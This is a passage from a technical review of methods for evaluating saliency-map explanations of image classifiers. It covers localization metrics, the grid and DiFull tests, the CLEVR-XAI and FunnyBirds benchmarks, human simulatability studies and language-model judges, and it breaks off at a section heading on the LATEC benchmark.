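$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max S_i \in A_i\big]$$

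Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this test "extremely loose" because a single pixel decides the result. Two other measures use more of the map. The energy-based pointing game is the share of all the importance in the map that falls inside the region:

$$\mathrm{EBPG} = \frac{\sum_{p \in A} S(p)}{\sum_{p} S(p)}$$

Overlap, or intersection over union, first turns the map into a region $B$ containing every pixel above some threshold. It then divides the area that $A$ and $B$ share by the area they cover together:

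$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a boat fills 30% of a photograph, and a classifier recognises it by its sail, which makes up a fifth of the boat. A map that marks exactly the sail scores a hit in the pointing game and a perfect 1 for energy, but only 0.2 for overlap. A nearly blank map, in which every pixel is just above the threshold and one pixel on the boat is slightly brighter, also scores a hit, and about 0.3 for both energy and overlap. Overlap therefore ranks the nearly blank map above the faithful one. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, criticise overlap because it rewards maps that cover the whole object, while a classifier may rely on only part of it.

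Random guessing can also do well in the pointing game. If the box around the object covers a share $a_i$ of image $i$, a random pixel lands inside it with probability $a_i$. The expected score is therefore the average share:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PG}] = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i$$

If three boxes cover 90%, 60% and 27% of their images, random points should score (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.27) / 3 = 0.59 on average. The boxes in the 1,000 photographs used by Nishankar and colleagues also cover an average of 59% of the image, and random points scored 0.61 in their test. A method that scores 0.80 on these photographs is therefore only about halfway from chance to a perfect score, since (0.80 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.51. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre also scores well. Nishankar and colleagues also used exact outlines, because a point is less likely to land inside an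 outline than inside a box by chance.

The result also depends on how ties are handled. Quantus, a software library of tests for saliency maps, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest score lies in the region. A pixel-level map usually has only one such pixel, but in an attention map with 14 by 14 patches a whole patch is tied, and LIME gives the same score to whole segments of the image. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, which removed most of the advantage of LIME and of KernelSHAP, another method that scores segments.

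### Eight data sets with marked regions

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) collects eight data sets with marked regions, some drawn for the purpose and some taken from existing annotations. For the lung scans, up to four radiologists had outlined each nodule, and the benchmark kept the nodules that at least half of them agreed on. For pets and everyday objects, it uses the outline of the animal or object as a stand-in for a human explanation.

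They tested six post-hoc methods on two convolutional networks, and they also tested the attention map of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The table compares the attention map with whichever post-hoc method did best on the convolutional network ResNet-18.

| Task | Images | Marked region | Overlap: attention | Overlap: best post-hoc | Pointing: attention | Pointing: best post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
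| Man or woman | 5,000 | Drawn by annotators | 0.370 | 0.344 | 0.380 | 0.331 |
| Natural or urban scene | 5,000 | Drawn by annotators | 0.526 | 0.543 | 0.386 | 0.478 |
| Lung nodule | 5,250 | Radiologists' outlines | 0.157 | 0.150 | 0.305 | 0.290 |
| Pancreatic tumour | 361 | Outlines checked by a radiologist | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.285 | 0.245 |
| Prohibited item in an X-ray | 17,654 | Security inspectors' boxes | 0.204 | 0.167 | 0.766 | 0.698 |
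| Breed of pet | 7,390 | Outline of the animal | 0.306 | 0.186 | 0.273 | 0.374 |
| Action | 11,511 | Outline of the foreground | 0.335 | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.430 |
| Everyday object | 4,318 | Outline of the object | 0.512 | 0.543 | 0.316 | 0.330 |

Zhang and colleagues describe attention as a promising alternative to post-hoc methods and attribute its promise to the transformer's ability to combine distant parts of an image. The attention map scored higher than all six post-hoc methods for overlap on five data sets and for pointing on four. But the team ran no post-hoc method on the transformer, so the comparison is between maps from different classifiers, the same weakness as in the embryo study. The results tables also have no random baseline, so a pointing score of 0.273 on photographs of pets is hard to judge.

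Overlap and pointing scores often disagree, although both use the same marked regions. On the pet images, attention was far ahead in overlap but far behind in pointing. For ResNet-18, the correlation between the two measures was 0.85 for Integrated Gradients but only 0.09 for gradient × input.

All these scores measure plausibility. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a faithful map would highlight the water and get a low score, because the region marked as correct is the boat. Arras and colleagues mention a classifier that labelled a hilly landscape "herd of sheep" when it contained no sheep to score a map against.

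The pancreas scans could produce the same problem without anyone noticing. The normal scans came from one archive and the scans with tumours from another, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could introduce bias. A classifier might learn to recognise traces of the scanner or the processing instead of the tumour, and a faithful map would then score badly. All the pointing scores on this data set were below 0.3, but it isn't clear from the scores whether this is because the maps are poor, the tumours are small or the classifiers use something else.

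### Four photographs in a grid

The grid pointing game removes the need for outlines. A program puts four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and asks the saliency method to explain one class at a time. The score for photograph $x_i$ is the share of the positive importance $A^+$ that falls in its own quarter:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

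A perfect map scores 1 and an evenly spread map scores 0.25, regardless of the objects' size. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) used only photographs the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

The test cannot evaluate ordinary attention maps because they are the same for every class. The four scores for one grid are therefore shares of a single map. These shares add up to 1, so their average is 0.25 for any map.

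The grid pointing game can penalize faithful maps from class-specific methods because the network takes the whole grid as input. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two different dogs in opposite corners, where features of the second dog helped raise the network's score for the first. A faithful map for the first dog should therefore mark both, but the game would count the marks on the second as errors.

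### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues solved this with a setting called DiFull, short for "fully disconnected". The network processes each of the four photographs separately, and a separate copy of the classification layer computes the class score from each photograph's feature maps alone. The other three photographs have no connection to that score, so their pixels cannot affect it. Removing pixels gives a weaker guarantee, because a blacked-out patch may still influence a network through its shape and position, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*.

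Each test image has photographs of the same class in its top left and bottom right corners. A method that highlights anything typical of the class will mark both, even though only one can affect the score being explained.

Grad-CAM did exactly this, and a small example shows why. Suppose the grid has two cells, each with a feature value of 1, and the class score depends only on the first cell. The gradient is 1 for the first cell and 0 for the second. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 0.5 for the whole feature map, then multiplies both cells by it:

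$$\text{Grad-CAM: } 0.5 \times (1, 1) = (0.5,\, 0.5), \qquad \text{cell by cell: } (1 \times 1,\; 0 \times 1) = (1,\, 0)$$

Half of Grad-CAM's map lies on a cell that cannot affect the output. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which also use one weight per feature map, failed in the same way. Layer-CAM, which multiplies cell by cell, did not.

RISE also marked disconnected photographs. It gives a disconnected pixel roughly the average output over all the masks, which is usually well above zero. RISE can still rank these pixels below the useful ones, which is all that deletion and insertion require, but the grid score counts all positive importance. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 random masks per map, and about half the maps were visibly noisy.

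The plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all scored almost perfectly. So did Occlusion, which slides a small patch over the image and records how the output changes. This test is easy for gradient methods, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero by definition. On the ordinary grid, the same methods put nearly as much positive importance outside the correct photograph as inside it.

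Part of Grad-CAM's lead on the ordinary grid comes from explaining only the last part of the network, where the features already correspond to objects. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them to the same late layer. Heavily blurring the pixel-level maps from Integrated Gradients raised their scores above Grad-CAM's on one VGG network. The blurred maps may better summarize where the evidence is, but blurring also improved scores in ROAR and ROAD without adding information about the model.

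In the 2023 paper, Rao and colleagues repeated the tests on deeper convolutional networks, with similar results, and added layer-wise relevance propagation. One version of it beat every other method on the ordinary grid, but its performance depended heavily on the rules for passing relevance between layers. It also depended on the network's internal steps, and some ways of rewriting those steps without changing the network's outputs could lead the method to assign relevance to disconnected photographs.

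DiFull can prove that a map is wrong, which few other tests can do. But a perfect score doesn't prove that a map is right. Nobody knows which pixels matter inside the connected photograph, so a method that marked a random spot in the correct quarter would also score perfectly.

### Questions about coloured shapes

Researchers have used artificial images to test maps at a finer scale than quarters of an image. Arras and colleagues designed CLEVR-XAI, which uses 10,000 computer-drawn scenes, each with three to ten spheres, cubes and cylinders on a grey surface. The model receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" and chooses one of 28 answers. For this question, a map should mark the area within the sphere's exact outline. The target object depends on the question, so a map that always marks the most noticeable object will fail.

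The model combines a small convolutional network with a network that processes the question, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues scored its maps by mass accuracy, which has the same formula as the energy-based pointing game, and by rank accuracy. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the target, where K is the number of pixels in the target. The table gives averages over correctly answered simple questions.

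| Method | Mass on the target | Rank accuracy on the target | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The researchers tried several versions of each method and reported the one that scored best against the outlines. This helped some methods a great deal. Integrated Gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with a baseline image of the average colour but only 0.27 with the usual black one. Someone explaining an ordinary classifier has no such outlines to choose a version with, so the table shows what the methods can achieve, not what a typical user would get. Samek also helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that scored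 highest.

The ranking conflicts with the randomisation checks, which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that those checks are too far removed from the actual prediction. Their results show that guided backpropagation responds to the question, since about four fifths of the importance it assigned to objects fell on the target. This is consistent with the finding that its maps changed little when other networks were randomised, because a method can find the right object in a working model and still fail to reveal that a model is broken.

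Grad-CAM probably scored poorly for two reasons. Its maps are coarse and many of the targets are small; on targets of more than 1,000 pixels, its mass accuracy rose to 0.29 and its rank accuracy to 0.55. It also averages the gradients over the whole image, which discards information about where the question directed the model, much as in the two-cell example.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) goes further by letting researchers remove the evidence from an image. It contains 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. To remove a beak, the program draws the same scene again without it, which leaves no black square or blur.

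A bird without a beak would still be out-of-distribution for a classifier that had only seen complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore randomly removed zero to five parts from the birds in half of the training images. If several species matched the remaining parts, the classifier had to give them equal probability. This provided the main benefit of retraining while letting them test the same model they explained.

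To score a heat map, they add up the importance within each part. A part counts as important if it receives more than a certain share of the total. The six tests are:

- **Known parts:** the important parts should include a set that is enough to identify the species.
- **Preservation:** the prediction should stay the same when only the important parts remain.
- **Deletion:** the prediction should change when the important parts are gone.
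- **Distractibility:** the map should not mark parts or background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.
- **Single deletion:** the importance of each part should match the drop in class score when that part alone is removed.
- **Target sensitivity:** for two other species that each share two parts with the bird, each species' map should favour the parts it shares.

The first four tests make up a completeness score. Single deletion is the only test of what Hesse and colleagues call correctness. If $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the importance scores and the measured drops for image $n$, then

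$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

so 0.5 means no relationship. The overall score is the average of completeness, correctness and target sensitivity.

| Method | Overall: VGG16 | Overall: ResNet-50 | Overall: ViT-B/16 | Correctness: VGG16 | Correctness: ResNet-50 | Correctness: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
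| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Attention rollout | none | none | 0.52 | none | none | 0.76 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | none | none | 0.86 | none | none | 0.74 |

The last column compares attention rollout with post-hoc methods on the same transformer, which the embryo study and Saliency-Bench did not do. Rollout scores close to RISE, the best method, and higher than Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Differences of about 0.03 mean little, because the correctness of Integrated Gradients changed by that much when Hesse and colleagues trained the transformer a second time.

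Rollout's low overall score comes from the target sensitivity test. Rollout produces the same map for every class, so the test doesn't apply to it, but the average counts the missing result as zero, even though random guessing would score about 0.5. Without this test, rollout averages 0.79, the same as RISE and slightly above Integrated Gradients at 0.77. Chefer and colleagues' method still scores highest, at 0.82.

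RISE gains nothing here from hiding pixels in the same way as the test, but it still had the highest correctness on the transformer and the second highest of the four methods on VGG16. On ResNet-50, however, it did little better than chance.

Correctness was the weakest point of nearly every method. Even RISE's score of 0.79 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58, and Grad-CAM's 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to 0.10. BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, had the best overall score, 0.90. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a heat map suits such a network because the network treats the patches mostly independently.

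### Does the model use what the designers planted?

Designers of synthetic images know which feature they put in each image, but a trained network may classify the image correctly without relying on that whole feature. Tjoa and Guan, for example, drew ten classes of artificial cells, with reference maps that give the features distinguishing the classes a higher value than the rest of the cell. Three of the classes differ only in the colour of a rectangular border, so the reference map marks the whole border. A network could classify these cells from the colour of one corner, and a faithful saliency map would then miss most of the reference region. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that their reference maps depend on human judgement.

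Arras and colleagues answer the objection by limiting the test to questions about the target's colour. Only the target's pixels show its colour, so a network that answers these questions correctly must be using them. The scores hardly changed, going from 0.85 to 0.87 for layer-wise relevance propagation and from 0.71 to 0.70 for Integrated Gradients. Arras and colleagues conclude that the model focuses on the target whatever the question is.

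The argument is convincing for questions about colour, and it resembles the reasoning behind selective dependence classification, where only one segment carries information about the label. It is less secure for other questions, because the evidence that the model behaves the same way on them comes from the saliency maps being tested. Arras and colleagues also concede that the outlines leave out shadows, which the model could use to recognise shapes.

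Even when a question asks about colour, the target may not be the only relevant object. To answer a question about a small metal sphere, the model has to tell it apart from a small rubber sphere nearby, so importance on the rubber sphere might be correct. For more complex questions, the test's designers could not settle on one region. If the question is how many objects are the same size as a brown sphere, the region could be the sphere alone or include the objects to be counted. They therefore tested several regions, and the mass accuracy of layer-wise relevance propagation ranged from 0.82 for the narrowest to 0.91 for the broadest that still depended on the question. The order of the methods stayed largely the same, which supports using the test for comparisons even if the exact scores are uncertain.

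FunnyBirds handles this better, because most of its tests measure what the trained network does. Hesse and colleagues removed background objects one at a time and found that at least 99% of them made almost no difference to the three standard networks. They removed parts in the same way and compared each map with the measured changes. If a network ignores the beak, removing it has no effect, and a map that marks the beak loses points even if the designers intended the beak to matter. The researchers who found the horse watermark made the same kind of check.

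The objection still applies to the known-parts test. Suppose a species can be identified from either its beak and tail or its wings and feet. A map that highlights the beak and tail gets a perfect score even if the network relies on the wings and feet. The deletion test would reveal this mistake, since removing the beak and tail would leave the prediction unchanged.

Single deletion, like the deletion correlation in the embryo study, handles redundant evidence poorly. If either pair of parts is enough for the network to classify the image, removing any one part may change almost nothing, and the correlation then compares the map with noise. This may be one reason for the low correctness scores. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which a real network need not do. Their "ground truth" therefore accurately records how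 the network responds to one kind of change, and another kind could give a different result.

### From toy images to photographs

A method that does well on imaginary birds may still do badly on photographs, where objects have no clear list of parts and backgrounds often carry information about the label. Hesse and colleagues compare their approach to a laboratory experiment, which gives up realism for control. They also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, and report that the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This is some evidence that the missing visual detail matters little, but it doesn't extend to backgrounds that help predict the label, since ignoring those would not improve a network's predictions. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images.

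Arras and colleagues argue that their scenes are more realistic than those in earlier toy tasks. The objects have shadows and often hide one another, which makes it harder for a model to recognise a shape from the empty space around it.

Results do not always carry over from one artificial data set to another. Grad-CAM had the lowest score in the CLEVR-XAI table, but on FunnyBirds it had the highest overall score of the methods tested on VGG16. That score was 0.86, and it dropped to 0.69 on ResNet-50 with the same birds and tests. Someone using Grad-CAM on photographs would need to know which of these cases their network and images resemble.

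## Asking whether people understand the model better

People look at saliency maps to learn about a classifier, but none of the tests so far checks whether they do. User studies measure this directly. If a map is a good explanation, someone who has studied a few examples should be able to predict the classifier's label for a new photograph, or notice when the label is wrong. For instance, someone who has seen several maps that mark the water in photographs of boats should expect the classifier to miss a boat on a trailer. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well people can predict a model's output. The classifier's own outputs are the correct answers, so this test needs neither a fill nor an outline of the object.

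### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the test with 1,150 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They analysed the answers of the 723 who passed a practice round, a quiz and some check questions. Each person went through three sessions with two phases:

1. **Training.** The participant studies five images, each with the classifier's label and a saliency map.
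2. **Test.** The participant sees seven new images without labels or maps and predicts which of two labels the classifier gave each one. The training images stay on the screen, so memory matters less.

The test phase has to leave out the maps because a map can reveal the label. If a method marked the top of the image for "wolf" and the bottom for "husky", people could predict every label without learning anything about the classifier.

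Each participant saw maps from only one of six post-hoc methods, or no maps, or control maps. The control maps marked whatever was eye-catching in the image and did not use the classifier. There were about 30 people in each of these eight groups for each task. The usefulness score after $K$ training images is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

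Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's label, $\psi^{(K)}$ is the prediction of a person who trained with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}$ is the prediction of a person who trained on the same images without maps. A score above 1 means the maps helped. An overall score combines the three sessions.

The three tasks were:

- **Husky or wolf.** The classifier had learned from biased photographs and relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
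- **Leaves.** The classifier separated two plant families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape.
- **Foxes.** A ResNet50 often confused two ImageNet classes, red fox and kit fox.

In the two animal tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the images, so a participant who simply named the animal would be right only half the time.

| Maps in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
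| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no maps. Grad-CAM had the largest effect, on the task with huskies and wolves, where people correctly predicted 84.1% of the labels in the last session, compared with 62.9% without maps. This task closely resembles the example of the boat and the water, so the result is good evidence that maps can help people discover that a classifier relies on the background.

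Different methods suited different tasks, and none helped with the foxes. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for the wolves but among the most useful for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its maps look like noise when the evidence is a broad area of snow, but work well for fine details such as leaf veins. Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse to show the veins.

### Why better maps may not help

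Colin and colleagues also compared the usefulness scores with deletion scores and found a weak relationship that was, if anything, negative. The least useful methods in the first two tasks had some of the best deletion scores. They infer that making maps more faithful does not make them more useful. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that deletion scores are a poor guide to usefulness. Each task compared only six methods, and deletion may measure faithfulness poorly because its scores depend on what fills the deleted regions.

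A later experiment controlled faithfulness directly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people line charts with highlighted stretches and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI had chosen. The researchers had decided which stretch of each chart determined the class, so they could make the highlight overlap it by 100, 85, 70 or 55%. Predictions were less accurate at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Faithfulness therefore matters to readers, at least for charts, but they may not benefit from the small differences that often separate saliency methods.

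Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. A correct prediction is therefore only partial evidence that someone understands the model.

Colin and colleagues looked for other reasons why maps failed on the foxes. They estimated each map's complexity by how well its image file could be compressed. Simpler maps were more useful for the wolves, but complexity did not explain the failure on the foxes. They favour the explanation that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the maps for both foxes mark the ears, the reader doesn't learn whether the classifier uses their size, shape or colour. The marked regions of the two fox species looked very similar under every method, and methods were generally less useful when these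 regions looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only three pairs of classes.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Many users care more about knowing when to trust a classifier than about predicting its output. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people without special training whether a ResNet-34's labels were correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the highest class score.

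Two control groups make this study especially informative. One saw maps from a program that finds the most noticeable object in a photograph, without using the classifier being explained. The other saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
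| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, there was no significant difference between the three kinds of map, including the one that ignored the classifier. On the dog images, people given Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than people given neither.

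All these scores are also low given how often the classifier was wrong. It was wrong on two thirds of the images, half of which the researchers had altered to fool it, so someone who answered "wrong" every time would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on the dog images.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for a normal mix of unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence reached 80.8% accuracy. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a map reached up to 88.8%. The maps may have helped here, but the maps with which people beat the program by 6 to 8 points included the map of the most noticeable object, so the benefit need not come from information about the classifier.

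*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared Grad-CAM with three models that produce their own explanations: BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. It ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class, so guessing would score 25%. The studies hid the class names so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The table gives the results for bird photographs, in percent.

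| Result | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions judged correct | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Wrong predictions judged correct | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Correct class chosen, model right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Correct class chosen, model wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | none | none |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions that came with an explanation. With Grad-CAM, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. They still said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9% more accurate, depending on the stakes.

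When the Grad-CAM classifier was wrong, 53.6% of participants' choices correctly identified the class it had predicted, but only 26.4% identified the true class. The maps may not be at fault, because a faithful map of a wrong prediction shows the evidence the classifier used, and a viewer may need to know a lot about birds to see that this evidence is bad.

The study also provides evidence on how attention models compare with post-hoc methods, but the results differed between its two tasks. ProtoPNet users were better at rejecting wrong predictions, while Grad-CAM users were better at choosing among four classes. As in the embryo study, each explanation came from a different classifier. Kim and colleagues also simplified the longer explanations. ProtoTree can make ten decisions, but participants saw the model's earlier ones and made only the last two. Colin and colleagues object that this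 hides a drawback of complex explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants could not see how strongly each prototype matched the image, even though such models use the strength of these matches to decide.

Both studies checked whether maps that located the object better also helped people more. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between people's accuracy and the pointing game or overlap scores. In HIVE, the correlation between these scores and people's confidence in a prediction was close to zero.

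### Highlighting words with self-attention

User studies have also tested attention weights, though on text. *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) averages the class token's attention weights over the heads in the last layer of a small language model. These averaged weights are the text version of the usual attention map in a vision transformer.

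The participants worked at one data science consulting firm. Each labelled 100 short texts, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or film descriptions by genre. They were told to work as quickly and accurately as possible, except in the first task, which had no instructions about speed. Blue shading marked the words that attention, LIME or SHAP scored as important, or words chosen at random. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. The table gives the average time per text and the share of correct labels.

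| Task | Attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 10.52 s, 96.1% | 10.83 s, 96.4% | 10.74 s, 95.4% | 11.21 s, 95.2% |
| Horror or comedy | 9.13 s, 80.9% | 8.72 s, 79.1% | 8.74 s, 80.4% | 8.79 s, 79.9% |
| Action or drama | 10.85 s, 85.9% | 11.25 s, 84.9% | 11.66 s, 80.0% | 12.28 s, 83.0% |

People were significantly faster with attention than with random shading in the first and third tasks, by 0.7 and 1.4 seconds respectively, but the difference in the second task was not significant. Bhan and colleagues conclude that attention helps about as much as LIME and SHAP and requires no extra computation.

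The study has no group that read unshaded text. Random shading may distract people, so we can't tell whether attention made them faster than they would have been with no shading. The paper also reports 100 participants in one place and 200 in another, and mixes up the two genre tasks.

A more basic problem is that participants gave their own labels for the texts and did not predict the model's. The model had classified all the texts correctly. Shading the word "terrible" in a bad review would help people label it faster even if the model had relied on something else, such as the review's length. The experiment therefore measures the plausibility of the shading, not its faithfulness.

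### When an unfaithful map passes

Prediction tests are harder to pass with a map that only looks convincing, but such a map can still pass. Suppose a method ignores the classifier and always marks the background. People who saw its maps for the husky classifier would probably learn to look at the snow and predict the labels well. The same method would mislead them about a classifier that used the animal, so detecting the flaw requires testing each method on both classifiers.

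Unfaithful explanations can more easily score well on tests of whether people can spot a model's errors. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a text system that highlights sensible words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. This system would get an excellent score without being faithful at all.

The results also depend heavily on the task. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and found that the maps commonly had no effect or even did harm. They usually helped people judge the AI only when its prediction was wrong, and usually helped people judge the image only when the prediction was right. The choice of saliency method had surprisingly little effect, which makes it hard to rank methods this way.

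The choice of participants also matters. Most people know everyday objects but not dog breeds, which is probably why maps seemed to help with the objects but not the breeds. Machine learning experts did not do better with maps. In Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet task, five experts scored 68.0% with Grad-CAM and six scored 76.7% with similar photographs, but these groups are too small to support firm conclusions. None of these studies tested the doctors or inspectors who might use such maps at work.

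Studies with people can be inexpensive. Colin and colleagues put the cost at $50 per method and task, and one of the HIVE studies cost $70, far less than training the 2,700 networks that ROAR needed. Kim and colleagues say that designing the study takes most of the effort. But small groups give imprecise results. In the distinction task, individual scores with Grad-CAM had a standard deviation of 33 points. With that much variation and 50 people per group, two methods' average scores would have to differ by about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

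### Language models as judges

*XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the need for participants by having a language model, GPT-5.4, rate explanations. The model is prompted to act as a developer, data scientist, manager or end user, and rates each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. The study collected 17,252 sets of ratings and reports a rank correlation of 0.693 with human ratings.

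None of this material includes saliency maps of images. All the data are tables of numbers and categories, such as customer records, and the only pictures are charts of the explanations. The human comparison is also narrow, because it used 48 people and four written explanations of predictions about whether one customer would leave, based on that customer's record. The correlation was calculated from 32 points, since the four explanations were each rated on eight qualities.

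Pooling the qualities makes this figure hard to interpret. Suppose people and the language model both rate every explanation higher for clarity than for actionability, and likewise agree on the order of all eight qualities. Suppose they also rank the four explanations in exactly opposite orders on every quality. If the ratings for different qualities never overlap, the sum of squared rank differences is 8 × 20 = 160, and the correlation is still

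$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 160}{32\,(32^2 - 1)} \approx 0.97$$

A high pooled correlation therefore doesn't show that the judge can tell a good explanation from a bad one. The separate correlations range from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability. The correlation for faithfulness is 0.8, but two random orders of four items agree at least that well one time in six. Fleischhauer and colleagues call the separate correlations exploratory and say that the judge should complement rather than replace human studies.

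A judge that sees only the explanation cannot check whether it is faithful to the model. The prompt describes the data, the type of model, the prediction and the explanation method, but the judge cannot change an input and see what the model does. If the judge were given a photograph of a boat, the label "boat" and a map highlighting the hull, the prompt would be the same whether the classifier used the hull or the water. The judge would therefore have no basis for rating the map differently in the two cases.

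The ratings are consistent with this concern. Rated faithfulness correlated at only −0.127 with a deletion test on the same kind of data, but at about 0.75 with a measure of the explanations' stability. Fleischhauer and colleagues say the second correlation may partly reflect higher scores for SHAP than for LIME on both measures. SHAP's faithfulness ratings averaged 2.23 points above LIME's. The prompt names the method, so the judge may be repeating claims about the two from its training data. Adding a chart to the text also raised the faithfulness ratings, although a chart of the same explanation can't make it more faithful. The human raters could not check faithfulness either, so agreement with them would not validate the judge's faithfulness ratings.

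In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected human judgments of saliency maps and other visual explanations, and built a score that predicts which ones people prefer. This score could replace some surveys of plausibility, but people may well prefer a map that highlights a ship's hull even when the classifier uses the water.

A language model can also take the participant's place in a prediction test and try to predict the classifier's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulated participants can bypass the explanations. A language model that can already guess the classifier's label from the input would score well whatever the map showed.

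## Two large benchmarks that reach different conclusions

Most of the studies so far ran a few tests on a few methods, so their rankings may depend on which tests and methods they chose. Two larger benchmarks ran many methods through many tests on several kinds of network. Klein, Lüth and colleagues introduced the LATEC benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* in 2024 and concluded that rankings of saliency methods typically carry over from one network design to another. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues concluded that the rankings do not reliably carry over. Both papers publish enough scores for readers to work out where the conflict comes from.

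### LATEC

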